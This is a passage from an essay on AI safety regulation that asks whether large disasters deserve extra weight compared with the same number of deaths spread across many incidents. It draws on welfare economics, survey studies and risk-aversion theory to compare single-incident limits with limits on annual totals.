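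Standard cost-benefit analysis would understate the harm from losing both doctors. As Greaves (2014) points out in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, the usual values of a life count only what it is worth to the person who would lose it, and ignore the effects on everybody else. Analysts can fix this by adding the missing effects, but these won't always make bunched deaths worse than spread-out ones. A dam failure might kill most of a valley's nurses and teachers, but it would also kill whole families, leaving fewer people to mourn the dead.

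Side effects should matter most in very large disasters. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the US population at the time. Sunstein would give priority to the risk to 200 million, because the social cost of losing so many would be far more than a million times the cost of losing 200. That seems right, but it depends on how well a society could recover, and it is little help in judging whether 50 deaths in one accident are worse than 50 in separate ones.

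### Scoring a coin toss

Once side effects are out of the way, is there any reason left to care about bunching? Economists study this with social welfare functions, which give each policy a score from its effects on everybody. Rheinberger and Treich compare several functions using an example from the economist Peter Diamond. There are two people, and a fair coin determines what happens under three policies:

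- Shared fate: both live if the coin lands heads, and both die if it lands tails.
- Random victim: person 2 dies on heads, and person 1 dies on tails.
- Fixed victim: person 2 dies either way.

All three have one expected death. Shared fate is the most catastrophic because both people may die, whereas exactly one dies under each of the others. Each survivor has a utility of 1 and each person who dies has a utility of 0, and u1 and u2 are the two people's utilities after the coin toss.

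The utilitarian function adds up everybody's expected utility. Under shared fate, each person has a 50% chance of living, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The other two policies also score 1.

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. They do this with a function φ that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The ex ante prioritarian function applies φ to each person's expected utility and adds the results. Shared fate and the random victim both score √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. The fixed victim scores √1 + √0 = 1, because all the risk falls on one person.

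The ex post prioritarian function applies φ after the coin lands, adds the two results and averages the sums over heads and tails. Under shared fate, the sum is 2 on heads and 0 on tails, which averages to 1. The other two policies leave one survivor either way, so they also score 1.

The catastrophe-sensitive function, which the economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed, averages this expression over heads and tails:

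(1 − (1 − εu1)(1 − εu2)) / ε

The number ε sets how much bunching matters. If ε is 0.5, an outcome with two survivors scores 1.5, an outcome with one scores 1 and an outcome with none scores 0. Shared fate therefore scores 0.75 on average, and the other two policies score 1. A negative ε reverses the preference, so shared fate scores 1.25 on average if ε is −0.5.

Marc Fleurbaey's "equally distributed equivalent" comes from a concern for equality. It is the utility level that would be as good as the actual outcome if everybody had it. With square roots, this is the square of the average of √u1 and √u2. It equals 1 if both people live, 0.25 if one does and 0 if neither does, so shared fate averages 0.5 and the other policies average 0.25.

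| Welfare function | Shared fate | Random victim | Fixed victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe-sensitive (ε = 0.5) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The utilitarian function and both prioritarian functions give shared fate and the random victim the same score. Rheinberger and Treich point out that popular economic models of climate change also give no weight to whether deaths are bunched together, because they use a utilitarian function. That may surprise people who think of climate policy as a way to avoid catastrophe.

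Fleurbaey's function favours outcomes in which neither person does better than the other, even though in one of them both die. This preference for a shared fate resembles Schelling's advice to the family, but it can't be justified as a way to avoid bereavement.

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, applies the same square-root formula in two ways and gets opposite rankings of shared fate and the random victim. The formula penalises inequality when it is applied to the two people within each outcome, which gives the scores in the table's last row. It can also be applied to the average utility in each outcome, where it penalises the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. Shared fate then scores 0.25, because its average utility is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while the random victim scores 0.5, because its average is 0.5 either way.

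Bovens doesn't think one of these is always right. In an example about contaminated food, a policy analyst might worry most about a mass outbreak if the illness is fatal. If the worst result is a ruinous medical bill, the analyst might worry more about a few people bearing the whole cost. This sensibly describes what people care about, but it means a general dislike of uneven results can't settle whether to prefer bunched or spread-out deaths.

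### The price of sensitivity to bunching

The functions in the table that are unaffected by bunching are all separable, meaning that they score each person only on that person's own prospects or outcome and then add up the scores. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, whether or not the parts are correlated. Each person has a 50% chance of living under shared fate and under the random victim, so a separable function must give the two policies the same total.

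A function ranks one of them above the other only if the value it assigns to saving one person depends on what happens to others. With ε at 0.5, the catastrophe-sensitive function adds 1 for saving person 1 if person 2 dies, but only 0.5 if person 2 lives. Fleurbaey's function adds more for saving person 1 if person 2 lives (0.75) than if person 2 dies (0.25).

According to Rheinberger and Treich, many scholars object that under catastrophe aversion, people whom a policy doesn't affect could change how good the policy is. For example, a hospital might be able to save one patient by fixing an AI tool. Under a catastrophe-averse function that covers the whole country, the fix would be worth more in a year when floods had killed thousands of people, even though the patient would benefit just as much. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the deaths from one system, but would then need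 a reason for excluding other deaths.

The function also conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which one policy is better than another if everybody prefers it. Suppose a weighted coin raises each person's chance of living under shared fate from 50% to 66%. Both people would prefer this to the random-victim policy, and the expected deaths fall from 1 to 0.68. But with ε at 0.5, the improved policy scores 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.99, and the random-victim policy still scores 1. The function ranks the improved policy lower, despite the large gain in both people's chances, because they would live or die together. A smaller ε reduces the chance of survival that both people can lose this way, but any positive ε allows some loss of this kind.

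A defender of catastrophe aversion could reply that a planner knows something individuals' odds leave out. Under the random-victim policy, the planner knows that exactly one person will die, which neither person can learn from their own 50% chance. Perhaps the planner should judge the results and not just the odds. That is a fair point, but it doesn't favour catastrophe aversion in particular, because Fleurbaey's function is also based on results and ranks shared fate higher.

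So the case for treating bunching as bad in itself looks weak, at least when some of the people at risk will survive whatever happens. Side effects are a much better reason to worry about disasters. Researchers can also estimate side effects, whereas no measurement could reveal the right value of ε.

### Why sharing risk equally can increase bunching

A regulator who still wants to avoid bunching deaths together may have other aims that conflict with this, such as fairness in who bears the risk. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

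An example with two people whose risks are independent shows why. If Ann has a 75% chance of dying and Bob has a 25% chance, the probability that both die is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 25%. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so sharing the risk equally makes it more likely that both people die, and also more likely that neither does.

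A follow-up, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), describes the conflict with a larger group. One policy is certain to kill one as yet unidentified person, and the other gives each of N people an independent 1-in-N chance of dying. If N is 100, the independent risks have a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing at least two. Keeney's equity condition favours the independent risks, and catastrophe aversion favours the one certain death.

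But if a fair lottery picks the victim, each person's risk is 1% under both policies, so fairness gives no obvious reason to prefer the independent risks. Keeney's result favours them anyway because its utility function depends only on the number of deaths, so it can't distinguish a lottery from a policy that always kills the same person. The lottery spreads the risk equally and rules out a second death. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (Bovens and Fleurbaey, 2012) likewise found that both kinds of aim are easier to satisfy together when the only outcomes are life and death than in the general case.

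The lottery avoids the conflict because its risks aren't independent. Bernard and colleagues analyzed the general case, in which risks can depend on one another. In their example, one person has a 50% chance of dying and another has an independent 25% chance. A new policy gives each a 37.5% chance. Whether deaths become more bunched depends on how closely the new risks are correlated. The table shows three of their cases and adds the case where the risks stay independent.

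| Situation | Both die | One dies | Nobody dies | Compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start: risks of 50% and 25%, independent | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | – |
| Equal risks, correlation −0.6 | 0% | 75% | 25% | Less catastrophic |
| Equal risks, correlation about −0.07 | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | The same |
| Equal risks, independent | 14.1% | 46.9% | 39.1% | More catastrophic |
| Equal risks, correlation 1 | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% | More catastrophic |

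Equalising the risks makes the situation more catastrophic only if the new correlation is above a threshold, about −0.07 here. If the correlation doesn't change, Keeney's conflict remains. With more than two people, the correlations between pairs don't settle which situation is more catastrophic, because risks that look unrelated in pairs can still be connected in larger groups.

When many people bear small, independent risks, the conflict is almost too small to matter. If the steady system's 10 million users share the risk equally, the variance of the yearly toll, a standard measure of spread, is 19.99996. If half the users bore all the risk, the variance would be 19.99992, a reduction too small to justify the unfairness. A shared fault affects the variance far more. The faulty-update system can spread its risk just as evenly, but its yearly toll has a variance of 39,600.

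Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system. It could narrow the gap in accident risk between skilled and unskilled drivers, but a software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day. Each driver's yearly risk might be lower than before and closer to everybody else's, while the chance of thousands of accidents at once rose from almost nothing. A limit on individual risk would reflect the improvement but not the added chance of a mass accident.

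## Do people want regulators to give extra weight to large disasters?

Even if deaths are no worse for happening together, a regulator might limit large accidents more strictly because the public wants it to. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an early attempt to estimate the risks of nuclear power, compared an accident that happens once a year and kills one person with one that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000. Both average one death a year, but according to the study, society generally views the large accident less favorably, and even seems to accept much more total harm when it comes from many small accidents.

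The study cited how the public and the news media react to aircraft crashes and car accidents as a clear sign of this attitude. It reported 55,791 deaths from motor vehicles in the United States in 1969 and 1,778 from air travel. But cars and aircraft differ in other ways besides how many people die in each accident. For instance, drivers have some control over their own safety, while airline passengers have almost none.

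The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also suggested that people may assume a large accident is likely if it is possible at all. Someone who believes this expects more deaths from nuclear power than engineers do, so they have a reason to fear it even if they give large accidents no extra weight.

Researchers can separate these explanations by stating the probabilities and asking people to choose. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from such studies, published between 1981 and 2012. People leaned towards the more bunched risk in 13 of them and the less bunched risk in three, and the other three were mixed.

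### Trains and roads

In one of several surveys used in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. Rheinberger and Treich report that more than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

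Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Reportedly, 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, but this figure may include people who thought the two equally bad, since they would also have disagreed with the statement. Asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

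The same study helps explain the contrast between cars and aircraft. People valued safety on the Underground well above safety on the roads because of differences in control, voluntariness and responsibility, and the possibility of a large accident did not add to the gap.

Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, found much the same in two surveys, one face to face and one online. People did not put a significantly higher value on preventing a death in an accident that killed several people than in one that killed a single person. They did put a higher value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the railway than on preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

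Some researchers instead estimate a formula in which an accident that kills N people counts as much as N^α accidents that kill one person each. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If it is above 1, one large accident is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents, and if it is below 1, the large accident is less bad. In a 2010 study of road safety, Rheinberger had people choose between scenarios with different numbers of accidents and deaths, and estimated an α of 0.84. An accident that kills six people would then count about as much as 4.5 accidents that kill one each.

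Rheinberger's second method was one that Abrahamsson and Johansson had used in 2006. A person states the death toll that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researcher uses that answer to build the next gamble. Repeating this produces a series of death tolls, each worse than the last by the same amount in that person's view. If the gaps between the tolls widen, each further death matters less to that person than the one before, so α is below 1. Rheinberger and Treich report that α was below 1 for most people in both studies.

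### Studies that found the opposite

Section 3 described a choice between the certain death of one person, not yet identified, and an independent 1-in-100 risk of death for each of 100 people. Hammerton and colleagues reported in 1982 that 100 of 118 people approved of the certain death, which rules out more than one death. The answers probably came from a 1980 pilot survey in Newcastle. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation in the United Kingdom*, say that people in that survey coped well with probabilities, so simple confusion isn't an obvious explanation. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

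Hubert and colleagues (1991) asked 22 senior French officials what chance of an accident with 100 deaths, and what chance of one with 1,000, would seem as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of one with 10. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The officials' answers showed a strong aversion to the larger accidents.

This is a tiny sample, and Rheinberger and Treich warn that the officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. But there is a hint of the same difference in Sweden, where Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found that the general public would rather prevent frequent single-death accidents than rare large ones. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent the large accidents, about 40% the small ones, and the rest had no preference. If officials do worry more than the public about large accidents,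 this might help explain why some industrial safety rules are especially strict about them.

The best evidence that the public sometimes wants extra protection from large disasters comes from a 2006 study of nuclear power. Itaoka and colleagues studied how much people would pay to reduce the risk of death from nuclear and fossil-fuel power. The survey described nuclear accidents that would kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Participants based their choices on how many people an accident would kill and paid little attention to its probability.

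These accidents were far larger than those in Rheinberger's road study, and they involved a rare and dreaded technology that individuals can't control. It is hard to know which difference mattered most. None of these surveys asked about AI, but an AI-assisted biological attack has more in common with a nuclear accident than with a car crash, so people might well react to it similarly.

### How wording changes the answers

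The best-known question about bunched deaths is the "Asian disease problem", which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and people must choose between two programmes. Under the first, exactly 200 live and 400 die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that everybody lives and a two-thirds chance that everybody dies. Both have 400 expected deaths, but the deaths are more bunched under the second.

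When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain result, but when it described them as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Taken at face value, the first set of answers supports giving extra weight to large disasters and the second opposes it, although the programmes are the same. In a 2001 study by Druckman, 43% chose the certain result when the question mentioned both lives saved and deaths. That is roughly midway between the 68% who chose it when the question mentioned only lives saved and the 23% who did when it mentioned only deaths.

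The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may not be contradicting themselves. They could take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain programme look better than the gamble, and "400 will die" to mean at least 400, which makes it look worse. Yeo reports in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* that the effect disappeared when Mandel's questions said what would happen to everyone or used the word "exactly".

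The wording of questions also matters for interpreting the rest of the evidence. Fischhoff found in 1983 that at least 70% of people chose the gamble in every version of a question with between 100 and 100,000 deaths. The question covered much larger disasters than most of these studies do, but it described the outcomes as deaths, which makes people more likely to gamble.

In 2009, Olivola and Sagara changed people's answers to the disease problem just by first showing them different patterns of death tolls from other events. People's choices may therefore depend on which disasters they have recently heard about.

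### Why people might prefer bunched risks

One possible reason is that people become numb to large numbers. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people were largely insensitive to how many lives a programme saved when many more lives were at risk. If 1,000 deaths don't feel ten times as bad as 100, one disaster that kills 1,000 people will seem better than ten that kill 100 each. Regulators have no good reason to copy this, since each death matters no less when many people die.

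Blame is a better reason. After Rheinberger's study, participants said planners should be accountable for repeated small accidents, but they tended to attribute a rare large accident to chance. Repeated accidents do often show that somebody has failed to fix a known problem. But a large accident can also result from years of neglect, so its rarity doesn't excuse whoever was in charge.

People also dislike choosing who will die. In another of Keller and Sarin's questions, a health officer has a limited supply of serum for 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 who live in the north would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 in the south with a 15% risk. Ten people would die on average under either plan, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

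Rheinberger and Treich count this as a preference for the more bunched risk. That is technically correct, but the standard deviation of the death toll is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference hardly anybody would notice. Participants also said which plan was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. This result is about fairness, so counting it among the 13 results in favor of bunched risks makes that preference look better supported than it is.

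Yeo removed the fairness problem by adding a lottery. In one case, a ship's captain can either save exactly 45 of 50 stranded people, with a lottery deciding who is left behind, or try a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. Another case involves a toxic gas leak in a factory. Both cases also have versions in which the chance that everybody survives is only 10%. Participants could answer that one option was morally required, that the other was, or that either was permissible.

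In both cases, participants were least likely to say that the certain result was required, and Yeo found no sign that the answers depended on the probability. About half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, leaving 201 usable answers, and the differences between the three views could be due to chance. Still, the study shows that many people don't think either choice is wrong, which researchers can't learn from surveys that force people to pick one.

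Nearly all of these studies also rely on hypothetical choices, because no experiment can put hundreds of lives at stake. In some experiments with real money, people paid more to insure against a loss that would strike each person independently than against one they would all share, which fits a preference for sharing bad luck. But the losses were only a few euros, so the results are a poor guide to how people feel about dying together in a disaster.

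The other, more serious weakness is that most of the questions involve fewer than 1,000 people, and researchers typically tell participants to ignore the wider social costs of the problem. Those costs are the best reason to worry more about large disasters (Section 3). The surveys are therefore weak evidence of what people would want if they took into account the loss of a town's doctors or the collapse of a power grid.

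### Are rare disasters already neglected?

Section 3 mentioned Sunstein's comparison of 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. He also includes a risk in between, a 50% chance of 400 deaths. All three risks have 200 expected deaths. Sunstein worries that governments would often address the risk of 200 million deaths last, because people tend to neglect very unlikely disasters.

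Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017) make a more general argument for this worry in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*. They distinguish between deaths whose number is fairly predictable, such as a country's road deaths, and deaths from an event that probably won't happen. They argue that people usually take more care to prevent the predictable deaths when the expected number is the same for both.

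Part of the problem is that common methods tend to underestimate low probabilities. Suppose 100 companies each run a copy of the rare-disaster system from section 1 (a 1-in-500 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths), and the copies fail independently. After ten years, about 98 of the companies will have seen no deaths and might conclude that their system is safe.

A company can also have good financial reasons to act as if the probability of a disaster were lower than it is. At the value of $8 million per life used in section 3, a company that had to pay for every death would owe about $160 million a year for the steady system and $80 billion for the rare-disaster system's one event. But a company with $2 billion in assets can't lose more than $2 billion, so its expected loss from that event is at most $4 million a year. It therefore has 40 times as much financial reason to make the steady system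 safer, even though both systems have the same expected number of deaths.

Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical reason to treat the two kinds of deaths differently. They add that a risk can be unpredictable for one decision-maker but predictable for society. If 500 companies each ran an independent system like this, the country should expect about one disaster a year, even though each company could reasonably expect never to have one. They suggest correcting the neglect through regulation, compulsory liability insurance or other policies. An insurer that had to cover the whole $80 billion would want at least $160 million a year in premiums, so the company would face the full expected cost.

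This argument supports giving rare disasters equal weight, not extra weight. It can justify a strict single-incident limit if companies would otherwise ignore such events, but the limit would be correcting a mistake about probability or a gap in liability. If a regulator had already fixed both, the argument would give no reason to favour preventing one large accident over many small ones.

### Should public preferences settle the question?

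The usual case for following public preferences comes from cost-benefit analysis. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, its basic ethical principle is that public decisions should reflect the preferences of the people they affect, including how strong those preferences are. This is sensible when people are deciding how much of their own money to spend on their own safety.

Even then, people find small probabilities difficult. In a 1982 British survey with 1,103 usable questionnaires, people said how much extra they would pay to cut their risk of dying on a coach journey by 4 in 100,000 and by 7 in 100,000. They also answered a question of the same form about car safety features. Leaving aside those who would pay nothing, over a third of the sample gave the same amount for the smaller and larger reductions in both questions. People who don't distinguish between 4 and 7 in 100,000 are unlikely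 to give a reliable answer about a risk of one in a million.

Preferences can also change quickly after an accident. A study by Huang and colleagues found that after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought an accident at their plant was much more likely and the risk much less acceptable. A limit based on public opinion might therefore stay loose until the first large disaster and then become much tighter, even if people learned little from the disaster about the other systems the limit covered.

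The choice of α also affects how many people die. With an α of 1.2, a regulator would prevent one accident that kills 100 people rather than 250 accidents that kill one person each. If the road study's α of 0.84 held for larger accidents, the regulator would save 48 people in separate accidents rather than 100 in a single one. Both choices look hard to defend to the people who would die because of them, unless the regulator can point to some further harm that the choice prevents.

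Slovic and colleagues argue that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents signal future trouble. A small AI accident that reveals a fault in a widely used model might deserve a stronger response than a larger one whose cause engineers already understand. A regulator could ask the public which kinds of harm matter to them and how much they would give up to avoid each, without asking them to choose α.

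## Does risk aversion support a limit on incidents or on totals?

A person who takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing is risk averse, since the gamble is worth $50 on average. Regulators can likewise accept a slightly higher expected death toll to reduce the chance of a terrible year. They might do so because each additional death counts for more than the last, because bad outcomes deserve more weight than their probabilities give them, or because nobody knows the probabilities. All three are reasons to care about how many people could die in a year, but not about how many incidents cause those deaths.

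### When each further death counts for more

Suppose a regulator scores each year by squaring the number of deaths. One death scores 1, two score 4 and ten score 100, so each death adds more to the score than the one before. A system's overall score is its expected yearly score, calculated in the same way as expected deaths.

The three example systems from section 1 each have 20 expected deaths a year, but their scores are far apart:

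- The steady system's toll varies a little around 20. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and for many small, independent risks the variance is about the same as the average. The score is 20² + 20 = 420.
- The faulty-update system has a 1-in-100 chance of 2,000 deaths, so it scores 2,000² ÷ 100 = 40,000.
- The rare-disaster system has a 1-in-500 chance of 10,000 deaths, so it scores 10,000² ÷ 500 = 200,000.

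The regulator could instead square the deaths in each incident and add up the squares. Every death in the steady and faulty-update systems is a separate incident, and 1² is 1, so both systems score 20.

| System | Expected deaths | Squaring the year's total | Squaring each incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 20 | 420 | 20 |
| Faulty-update | 20 | 40,000 | 20 |
| Rare-disaster | 20 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

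Squaring the deaths in each incident fails to account for the faulty-update system's terrible years, just as the single-incident limit did in section 1. A regulator who wants to avoid such years should square the year's total deaths, which supports an annual-tail limit. Squaring the deaths in each incident makes sense only if something about the event itself makes its deaths worse, for example if sudden damage is harder to recover from.

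An annual-tail limit is only a rough substitute for the squared score. The system in section 1 with a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of killing 400,000 people passes the limit, but its squared score is 8 million, 40 times the rare-disaster system's.

Squaring is also a strong assumption. It makes the 10,000th death in a year count 19,999 times as much as the first. If the regulator instead raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.2, the three systems score about 37, 91 and 126. They stay in the same order, but the rare-disaster system is about 3.4 times as bad as the steady one, compared with nearly 500 times under squaring.

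### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, the value of a risky option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a function r, which describes a person's attitude to risk. For an option with two possible outcomes, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

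where p is the probability of the better outcome. With more outcomes, each further improvement gets a weight of r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less, so the worst outcomes matter more.

Buchak compares a stable job, which has a utility of 4, with a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7, which averages 4.01. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.10. A cautious person therefore takes the stable job, even if they assign each outcome the same utility as someone who goes by the average.

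If each death counts as −1 and r(p) is still p², the rare-disaster system has a value of −10,000 + 0.998² × 10,000, or about −40. The faulty-update system has a value of −39.8, and the steady system about −22.5. Using p² is equivalent to imagining two independent versions of the year and counting only the worse one. The steady system does better because its two versions would be much alike.

This kind of caution is much milder than squaring the number of deaths. It can at most double the weight of a rare disaster, and it gives almost the same weight to a 1-in-100 chance of 2,000 deaths as to a 1-in-500 chance of 10,000.

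The answer also depends on whether the regulator applies the formula to each user's risk or to the whole year's deaths. Each user faces the same risk under all three systems. If the regulator applies the formula to one user at a time, each risk counts about double, and the total comes to about 40 deaths for every system. The steady system looks better only if the regulator applies the formula to the whole year's deaths.

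Buchak's theory is mainly about what is rational for an individual. Buchak has also argued that society should give more weight to the worse off, because rational people who didn't know their own place in society would be risk averse. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* objects that this approach leads to choices that rational individuals would unanimously reject. That is a serious problem for a regulator, who is supposed to act on those people's behalf.

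### When nobody knows the probability

People are ambiguity averse if they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones. Stefánsson describes one rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown, which is to calculate each option's expected utility under every probability that fits the evidence and choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

For example, engineers might know only that the dam software's yearly chance of disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Its expected deaths are then between 10 and 100 a year, and the rule uses 100. If the steady system's record shows an average of between 18 and 22 deaths a year, the rule uses 22. Some people find this too pessimistic and would take a weighted average of the best and worst estimates. Equal weights give 55 for the dam software and 20 for the steady system.

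The steady system ranks higher here because of its record, rather than the small size of its incidents. A new medical assistant whose mistakes are hard to trace might cause anywhere from 5 to 200 deaths a year, and the rule would then rank it below the dam software. Ambiguity aversion doesn't require a separate kind of limit either, because a regulator could apply the total-harm limit of 25 expected deaths to the highest plausible estimate. The dam software would then exceed the limit.

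It isn't clear that people are ambiguity averse about disasters. Rheinberger and Treich note that in experiments on unlikely losses, people tend to prefer unknown probabilities to known ones.

### Samuelson's bet

A common reply to this caution is that risks even out when there are enough of them. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, describes offering colleagues a bet at lunch. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One refused the single bet but offered to take 100 of them, because the law of large numbers made a profit almost certain.

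The 100 bets would win $5,000 on average, with about a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing money overall. But the largest possible loss would rise from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility must refuse the whole series if they would refuse one bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person would turn down the last bet whatever happened in the first 99, so they would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

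Adding more risks doesn't make the total risk smaller, and the fallacy is to think it does. If the steady system doubles its users to 20 million, its expected deaths double from 20 to 40 a year. The standard deviation of the yearly toll rises only from 4.5 to 6.3, so the toll becomes more predictable relative to its average.

A shared fault affects all users at once instead of each one independently, so adding users doesn't even reduce the variation as a share of the average. Doubling the faulty-update system's users doubles the deaths in its bad year to 4,000 and doubles the standard deviation from 199 to 398.

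Samuelson advised dividing up a risk. In his view, the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Similarly, ten separately built medical assistants could share the 10 million users, each with an independent 1-in-100 chance of an update that kills 200 people. The expected deaths would still be 20, but the squared score would fall from 40,000 to 4,360. This works only if the assistants fail independently.

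A single-incident limit can replace an annual-tail limit when incidents are independent. If they are also small, and a total-harm limit keeps their average number low, there is almost no chance of 1,000 deaths in a year. That chance may be larger if one cause can set off many incidents.

Stefánsson shows in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that Samuelson's argument about the bets needs a principle that many defenders of risk aversion reject. Under this principle, anyone who would prefer one option to another whichever of several events they learned had happened must also prefer it before they learn. Without this principle, a person can reasonably refuse one bet and accept 100, but then the right choice can depend on whether they consider the bets separately or together.

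### Whose decision is it?

That question matters in practice for AI because one design can settle thousands of decisions that people used to make separately. An AI system could act on behalf of each user, who faces one decision, or on behalf of the designer or regulator, who in effect makes all of them. Thoma (2022) calls this choice the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

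Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks it is reasonable to choose the first. Many participants in Yeo's survey (section 4) also accepted either choice in a similar case, although both options there saved the same number on average.

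Suppose a designer has to choose one policy for 100 independent rescues like this. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is again about 1 in 2,300. This is Samuelson's bet with lives instead of money, because each gamble saves either two more people than the safe choice or one fewer. Thoma thinks the safe policy would be unreasonably cautious here.

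The number of rescues needed depends on the odds. Thoma also considers a version in which the second accident offers only a 34% chance of saving three people, or 1.02 people on average. Over 100 rescues, the gamble would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 rescues.

In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car must either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 decisions, staying causes 300 deaths on average and changing causes 200. Squaring the deaths in each incident and adding the results gives staying the lower expected penalty, 300 against 400. Squaring the total deaths instead gives changing the lower expected penalty, about 40,400 against 90,300. Caution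 about each incident would therefore cause about 100 more deaths on average, and it wouldn't protect against a high total.

These results depend on the risks being independent. If one software error determined the outcome of all 100 rescues, the gamble would have a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A designer could then reasonably prefer to save 100 people for certain.

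Thoma gives reasons for AI systems to act on behalf of users. People reasonably disagree about risk, so users could choose their own settings, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for decisions that make sense only across thousands of cases. On the other hand, designers decide all those cases at once, and ignoring this can lead to avoidable deaths. Thoma thinks the right answer may vary with context.

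The case for the wider view is stronger for a deployment threshold, because whoever decides whether to release a model decides for all its users, and often for bystanders who never chose a setting. The developer knows the most about the system but sees only its own products. A state can add up risks across companies and check whether their systems could fail together, so it is better placed to set the limit.

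A state shouldn't count deaths from every cause together, though. Suppose a million people die each year from other causes and the state squares the total number of deaths in the country. Each of the three systems then adds about 40 million to the score, and the rare-disaster system adds only 0.5% more than the steady one. The state would be almost indifferent to bunching and would have little reason to go beyond a total-harm limit, except for enormous disasters. An annual-tail limit makes more sense for a group of systems that could fail together, even if different companies run them.

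### Can caution be irrational?

Some forms of caution conflict with basic principles of rational choice. In *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, Peterson (2002) proves that several conditions a catastrophe-averse rule ought to meet contradict each other. He concludes that people should give up "rigid" rules such as maximin, which compares only the worst possible outcomes. Maximin would treat a 1-in-500 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1-in-500-billion chance as equally bad. According to Stefánsson, aversion to outcomes below some threshold of badness also violates principles that are weaker than those of expected utility theory.

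Peterson proved a related result in 2006 about the precautionary principle, which calls for action against possible catastrophes even when the science is uncertain. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions that Peterson found to be inconsistent:

- If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, choose the one with a sufficiently lower chance of this, unless the risk is negligible.
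- Never prefer an option that does no better than another whatever happens.
- Rank all the options consistently.
- Accept that a small enough change in the chance of a fatal outcome can balance a change in the chances of better and worse non-fatal outcomes.

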